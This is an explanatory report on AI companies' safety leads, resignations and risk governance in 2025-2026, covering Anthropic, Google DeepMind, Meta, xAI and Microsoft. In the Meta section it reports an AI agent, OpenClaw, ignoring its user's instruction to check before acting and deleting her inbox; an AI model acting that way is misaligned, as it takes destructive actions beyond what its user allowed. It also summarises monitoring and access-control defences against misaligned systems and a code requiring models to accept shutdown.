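Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic on 9 February 2026, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* reported that he left the same day. He had joined in August 2023. Landymore wrote in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Sharma had led the safeguards research team since its start in early 2025. Sharma had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on one of the first AI safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Business Today's headline, *Anthropic's head of AI safety Mrinank Sharma resigns* (2026), overstated his role, since he led one of several safety teams.

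His letter is hard to use as evidence about Anthropic. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, not only from AI or biological weapons, and he drew heavily on the poets Rilke and William Stafford. He wrote that he had seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he did not identify a particular decision he thought was wrong. Leike's complaint about OpenAI was much more specific.

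Safety researcher Joe Benton's move to the evaluator METR shows that people can continue safety work after leaving an AI company. An outside evaluator can publish disagreements with a developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, noted that in October 2026 METR questioned the methods behind a risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. But an outside evaluator has less access than the company's own staff and no say in how the company trains the model. Anthropic also excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company from formal outside reviews of its Risk Reports, so a former employee would have to give up any shares before taking part.

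Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its general ability. He was not a safety lead. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, according to Stanciuc. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) dates the post to the 9th, perhaps because of a time difference. Coxon accused both companies of racing to build AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives", and said he was leaving the industry.

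Coxon thought the safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, though he did not call it fake. He wrote that researchers could see the danger but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems.

### The case for leaving

Coxon's point about competitors is difficult to answer from inside a single company. If staff at every company reason that a rival would only go faster, no company slows down, even if most employees would prefer that they all did. Someone who leaves and explains why at least stops supporting that reasoning, and may persuade governments to limit every company.

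Coxon also stopped contributing to what he feared. The argument for leaving is stronger for a pretraining researcher like him, who made Anthropic's models more capable, than for a safety lead like Sharma, who guarded against their misuse before resigning. But the two kinds of work overlap. Learning from human preferences, for example, began as safety research and later made chatbots much easier to sell. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a critic's essay, applies that label to Dario Amodei, Kaplan, Paul Christiano and others for scaling up OpenAI's GPT models.

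Respected safety leads and their teams also make a company's safety branding more believable, whether or not they can change its plans. On 18 November 2026, a coalition of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders attacked Anthropic's safety branding shortly before its planned stock market listing. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) quotes their complaint that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first".

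Resigning may attract attention, but nobody can count on it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, put views of Coxon's post at more than 100 million within days. Senators from both parties responded within about 48 hours. Leike's post on leaving OpenAI had drawn 6.1 million views, and Sharma's letter about one million in two days, although both men were more senior than Coxon. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mostly to timing. By September the American public had turned against data centres, and people tend to find a warning more plausible when they see it everywhere. A safety lead who resigned in the hope of a similar response would give up assured influence for a small chance of much more.

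### Hubinger's reply and the case for staying

The day after Coxon's post, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of that happening within the next decade at above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that they were not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, supported Coxon's account, and Benton called it "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg described Benton as still at Anthropic, but Benton had already left.

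Hubinger had made a similar argument to colleagues nearly a year earlier. He adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) from a document for Anthropic staff, and thanked Leike, Kaplan, Bowman, Perez and Olah for comments or discussion. He thought most current models were pretty well aligned, but that the hard part would come with systems smarter than the people overseeing them, and that today's methods might not work on those systems. If he is right, much of the work remains, and the people doing it will need access to the strongest models and a great deal of compute, both of which frontier companies have.

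Hubinger's reply also shows that a person can stay at a company and still speak out. A warning from the serving head of an alignment team is harder to dismiss than one from a former employee with a grievance, and Hubinger knows more about the current state of the work than anyone outside can. Coxon could answer that candour changes little if the company carries on as before. More than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Anthropic co-founders, had already asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, which they did not think their own companies could do alone.

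Joe Carlsmith gave a fuller defence of joining. A philosopher who had worked since 2019 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, he went to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character and constitution, the document on how the model should think and behave. In Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he supported restraint in developing more capable AI and did not think any company had an adequate plan for superintelligence, but he judged, with some uncertainty, that this might be the most useful job he could do. By his reasoning, a person can think the industry is behaving recklessly and still take a job in it if the work reduces the danger by more than it adds.

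That calculation is easy to get wrong when the employer pays well. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an Anthropic employee wrote that financial loss did not noticeably affect their thinking when they argued internally for commercially costly measures. Another reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences their decisions. The employee agreed that this was a real risk and that outsiders could reasonably suspect it. Carlsmith wrote that he spoke only for himself, but he had shown his essay to the communications staff of both organisations before he published it. The possible financial influence and the staff's early access are both reasons to want people with nothing to gain to check his argument, though neither shows that it is wrong.

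Amodei defends the company itself on similar grounds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and hold back their systems. He has long called his strategy a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier shows that careful development is possible and so raises the standard for everyone. In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin countered with a list that included $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research and the weaker scaling policy. Amodei conceded some mistakes. In reply, he listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, including strong safeguards against biological misuse and support for California's AI safety law, according to Mowshowitz.

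The two sides disagree most about whether such a company will hold back when it matters. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is the best evidence so far for staying, because the pause delays sales just before a stock market listing. But it came after public pressure from Coxon and others, so the people who left can claim some of the credit. Pausing general release also does not by itself stop a company from training stronger models or using them internally, where self-improving AI would first appear.

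### Google DeepMind's leads on the risk

In a 2011 interview with the blogger Alexander Kruel, Legg said the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and that he did not think anybody had a good estimate. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and in 2025 he was still running the AGI Safety Council.

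Shah, Dragan, Legg and many colleagues published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* in April 2025. They proposed two lines of defence against a misaligned system. Developers would first try to train the model well, using AI to help people oversee it, and then surround it with monitoring and access controls in case the training failed. They presented this as a research programme with many open problems, which is consistent with Hubinger's remark that nobody at Anthropic yet has a plan that would work for superintelligence. The paper suggests that they thought the problem was worth working on from inside the company.

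Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had not been a safety lead. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some of Google DeepMind's British employees had agreements that kept them from working for a competitor for up to a year after leaving. Such terms do not forbid criticism, but they can delay a move to a company with better safety practices.

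Nanda pressed for change without resigning. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that bar criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who go public when other channels fail. Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at Google DeepMind or at Anthropic, where he had worked earlier, but he wanted the protections in place before anyone needed them.

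## Meta, xAI and Microsoft: a safety head or shared responsibility

At Meta, the executive formally responsible for catastrophic risk also oversees model development. xAI had lost its best-known safety staff by February 2026, when its founder, Elon Musk, told critics that safety was everyone's job. Microsoft divides the work between a long-standing responsible AI office and a newer group that is trying to build superintelligence. These companies publicise their safety leads less than OpenAI or Anthropic does, so some dates below are only the earliest or latest on which a person is known to have held the post.

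| Company | Person | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Alexandr Wang | Chief AI officer, accountable for frontier risk | From June 2025; in post September 2026 |
| Meta | Summer Yue | Director of alignment and safety, Superintelligence Labs | Joined July 2025; in post March 2026 |
| Meta | Dawn Song | Vice president of AI research, hired for AI security | June to about October 2026 |
| xAI | Jimmy Ba | Co-founder leading research and safety | Until February 2026 |
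| xAI | Norman Mu | Post-training and reasoning safety | Left by February 2026 |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Chief responsible AI officer | In post by 2023 |
| Microsoft | Sarah Bird | Chief product officer for responsible AI | In post by 2024 |
| Microsoft | Mustafa Suleyman | Head of the superintelligence team | From November 2025 |

### Meta's safety leads

Meta's first responsible AI team worked on problems such as unfair treatment of different groups of users. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later OpenAI's head of preparedness, led it in its early years, when the company was still called Facebook. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had broken up the team and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. Meta said those members would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company. The team was not known for work on frontier risk, so the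 break-up is weak evidence of how Meta regarded that subject.

Meta reorganised its AI work again in June 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, put it under a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and made Wang the company's first chief AI officer, Fortune (2025) reported. Wang had run Scale AI, a company that labels training data. Yue, Scale's vice president of research, followed him in July to work on alignment and safety, according to TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025).

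Reporters have given Yue different titles. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) calls her director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", while 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* calls her director of safety and alignment. Searches found no later report that she had left. Felix Binder, a researcher on the labs' alignment team, says on his MATS profile page that he works on shaping a model's values early in training so that they survive the later stages.

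Yue became widely known in February 2026 because of an accident with her own email. She had told OpenClaw, an AI agent from another developer, to check with her before acting. The agent had done so on a small test mailbox, but on her full inbox it ignored the instruction and began deleting messages, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. The accident is poor evidence about Meta's own models. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, told a conference in Barcelona that if "the head of safety for Meta" was having problems, everyone should ask how to delegate to such systems safely. Yue was an alignment director and was not in charge of all safety at Meta, and Crawford's remark shows how easily outsiders confuse the two roles.

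### Who answers for risk at Meta

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* puts the chief AI officer in charge. Meta announced this version of the framework on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, along with a safety report on its Muse Spark model. The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Staff normally begin by testing a version of the model without its safety protections. The chief AI officer and a "Director of Alignment and Risk" use the results to assign the model a risk level, which determines the security it needs. Staff then add protections and assess the risk that remains. The director is responsible for carrying out this process and for the published reports. The chief AI officer supervises the director and must provide enough people, money and computing power to do the job well. This commitment gives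 no figure, unlike OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team.

Meta's rules are less clear about who can approve a release. One passage allows either the chief AI officer or the director to do so, but another requires the chief AI officer's approval. Perhaps Meta expects Wang to delegate routine decisions. If the two disagreed, Wang's decision would presumably stand, since he is the director's boss.

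Wang still held his post in September 2026, when he called alignment central to the promise that AI will benefit everyone, according to 格隆汇's *Meta首席AI官：AI能力加速发展，行业需审慎前行* (2026). The framework assigns duties to posts without naming who holds them, and searches of Meta's own pages and press coverage did not identify the director. Yue's title is the closest match to the director's, but Meta may have given the post to someone else.

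Wang's position resembles that of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who also has a senior role in building the models he must judge. Meta's safeguard against that conflict of interest is weaker. Under its planned procedure, employees will be able to report breaches of the framework anonymously, but every report, including any about Wang, will reach Wang, the director and an internal governance team. Anthropic brings in a board director for complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer.

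### The Virtue AI hires

In June 2026 Meta hired a second group of specialists, from the security start-up Virtue AI. Co-founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo joined Superintelligence Labs with other members of their team, according to an internal post described in Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Virtue AI sold software that attacks a customer's AI system to find weaknesses before launch and blocks dangerous actions once the system is running. According to 机器之心's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, Song, a professor at Berkeley and one of the most cited researchers in computer security, became a vice president of AI research.

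Meta split the three founders between two managers rather than putting them under one safety head. Li and Song reported to Nat Friedman, an executive at the labs, and Koyejo reported to Rob Fergus, who ran Meta's older research laboratory, FAIR. Before accepting, the team had discussed whether it would keep its research independence and be able to influence Meta's core systems, according to 雷峰网's *独家解读丨为什么是 Virtue AI？*, a sympathetic account published that July. Meta had already been a Virtue AI customer.

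The arrangement lasted just over three months. On 2 October, Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Gold (*Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, 2026) that it "didn't work out as planned" because of clashing work styles, and that the labs remained focused on AI safety, alignment and frontier risk. The next day, 전's *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속"* (2026) repeated Meta's explanation without a reply from the founders, and further searches found none.

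Only Meta's side is public, so it is unclear whether "work styles" refers to a disagreement about office habits or about how much testing a product needs before launch. It is also unclear whether the founders chose not to reply or were not free to. Yue's alignment team predated the hires, so Meta still had safety researchers after they left. But Meta had called their work "foundational" in June, and it either misjudged the people it was hiring or had not worked out what it wanted them to do.

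### xAI after its safety staff left

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, became an outside adviser to xAI when Musk launched the company in July 2023, but he had no team there. Inside the company, co-founder Jimmy Ba led both research and safety, and Norman Mu ran a team that worked on safety in the later stages of training. When Mu left, he listed his team's achievements as the company's first risk management framework, its first model cards (public descriptions of a model and its tests) and several rounds of safety training.

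In the August 2025 version of its framework, xAI planned to divide responsibility by appointing a "risk owner" for each major danger, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control. The framework did not name these owners. OpenAI later divided the work in much the same way, but under one head of safety.

Mu had left by mid-February 2026, along with Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behaviour. Ba, who had led both research and safety, announced his departure on 10 February. He thanked Musk and made no complaint. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, found the reasons for that month's exits unclear. Press coverage does not identify a clear successor to Ba or Mu.

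Ba left while SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, was taking over xAI, which had merged with Musk's social network X in March 2025. Musk suggested that the departures were part of organising xAI better. By mid-March 2026, nine of his 11 co-founders had left, along with about a dozen senior engineers, Fortune (2026) reported. People were leaving every part of the company, so the takeover may have had no particular effect on safety. The takeover made xAI part of a larger group that Musk also controlled and hoped to list on the stock market within months.

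Former employees gave a harsher account. *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) reports that one told The Verge Musk was "actively" trying to make Grok, xAI's chatbot, "more unhinged". Petrova (2026) quoted another saying that "safety is a dead org at xAI". The sources were anonymous, and at least one had left before the February departures and may not have known the latest arrangements. However, Grok's record makes the criticism easier to believe. Petrova reported that people had used it to make more than a million sexualised images, including some of real women and minors. xAI changed the chatbot to block such images only after some delay.

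Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, claims in a lawsuit that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was neglecting safety in developing Grok. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations. Ba and Mu were probably both still in their posts at the time, so if Kim is right, having safety leads did not protect an engineer who raised safety concerns.

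### Microsoft's two kinds of safety work

Microsoft has had an Office of Responsible AI since 2019. Crampton ran it and set company-wide rules, while Bird worked on building protections into products. A third group, ethics and society, helped product teams apply the rules. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in March 2023 that this group had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven after a reorganisation, and that Microsoft had since laid off those seven but kept Crampton's office.

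When Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, joined Microsoft in March 2024, the company relied on OpenAI for its most capable models. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's contract barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and limited how large a model it could train. Suleyman therefore started by running consumer products. Nadella (2024), the chief executive, announced the appointment to staff in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*. A new agreement with OpenAI lifted the restriction, and in November 2025 Suleyman formed a superintelligence team under his own leadership.

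Suleyman made the new team's safety promises himself. In an interview quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*, he said Microsoft would stop developing any system that might "run away from us" and would not release superintelligent tools without containment and alignment. He told Semafor that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission". Karén Simonyan, Microsoft AI's chief scientist, moved to the team, but a search did not identify anyone who leads safety within it. Unless someone else has the authority to stop the work, Suleyman would have to decide when his own project had become too dangerous to continue.

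Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, staff send their assessment of a highly capable model to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or to their delegates, who make the final decision on deployment. Crampton may be one of those officers, but the framework does not identify them. The draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, mostly concerns how models should behave. For instance, they must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than get around a rule. The published account of the draft does not identify who at Microsoft must judge whether a model meets that standard.

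### Safety as everyone's job

Musk defended shared responsibility when he was accused of dismantling xAI's safety department, replying that "everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). OpenAI's leaders have made a similar case for placing safety within research, but they still put one executive in charge.

Li had made a fuller case in July, before Meta let her go. She argued that an agent can take harmful actions, such as deleting a database, as well as give wrong answers like a chatbot. Steps that each look reasonable, such as reading a file, calling a tool and changing a setting, may together leak private data. A test just before launch is unlikely to find every such sequence, so Li wanted safety built in from the start by the people who design the product, decide what the agent may access and monitor it in use. She also wanted internal testers to work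 alongside developers throughout, and outside testers to check important releases.

Microsoft used a similar argument about its ethics and society team. John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team in 2022 that the company was moving more of the work into individual product groups, Platformer reported. He also said senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly, so the argument looks partly like a matter of convenience. A former member of the team said product staff often could not see how Microsoft's general principles applied to their work, and the team's job had been to show them. Spreading safety work across a company therefore requires specialists who can teach other staff, and Microsoft had just cut some of those specialists.

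### What one accountable head adds

Nobody at Meta, xAI or Microsoft appears to have publicly argued for a single head of frontier risk. Meta has come closest in practice by making Wang accountable, but its framework does not explain why the company chose one executive over a committee.

Crawford used the phrase "accountability laundering" to describe companies answering a failure by saying, in effect, that the algorithm did it. She proposed auditing every step an agent took to establish what went wrong and who was responsible. That requires clear responsibility for each step, which several people could share. A single safety head is more useful when the failure comes from how the steps combine, as in Li's example of harmless actions that add up to a leak. Each designer can then truthfully say that their part worked, and only someone responsible for the whole system has to explain the leak.

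Zuckerberg has reportedly argued that developers, not outside regulators, should decide how fast to develop AI. That strengthens the case for a safety head, because if companies are to restrain themselves, the public has a stronger claim to know who inside each one can say no.

A named head can still be a poor safeguard. The person may lack the power to stop a release, or may have that power but also strong reasons not to use it, as a chief AI officer racing competitors does. Li's and Crawford's proposals would work well together. Product and research staff would do most of the safety work, and one person who does not also run model development would be accountable for the result. On paper, Meta already has product and research staff do most of the safety work. To complete the arrangement, it would have to let its Director of Alignment and Risk block a release over Wang's objection, and tell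 the public who the director is.
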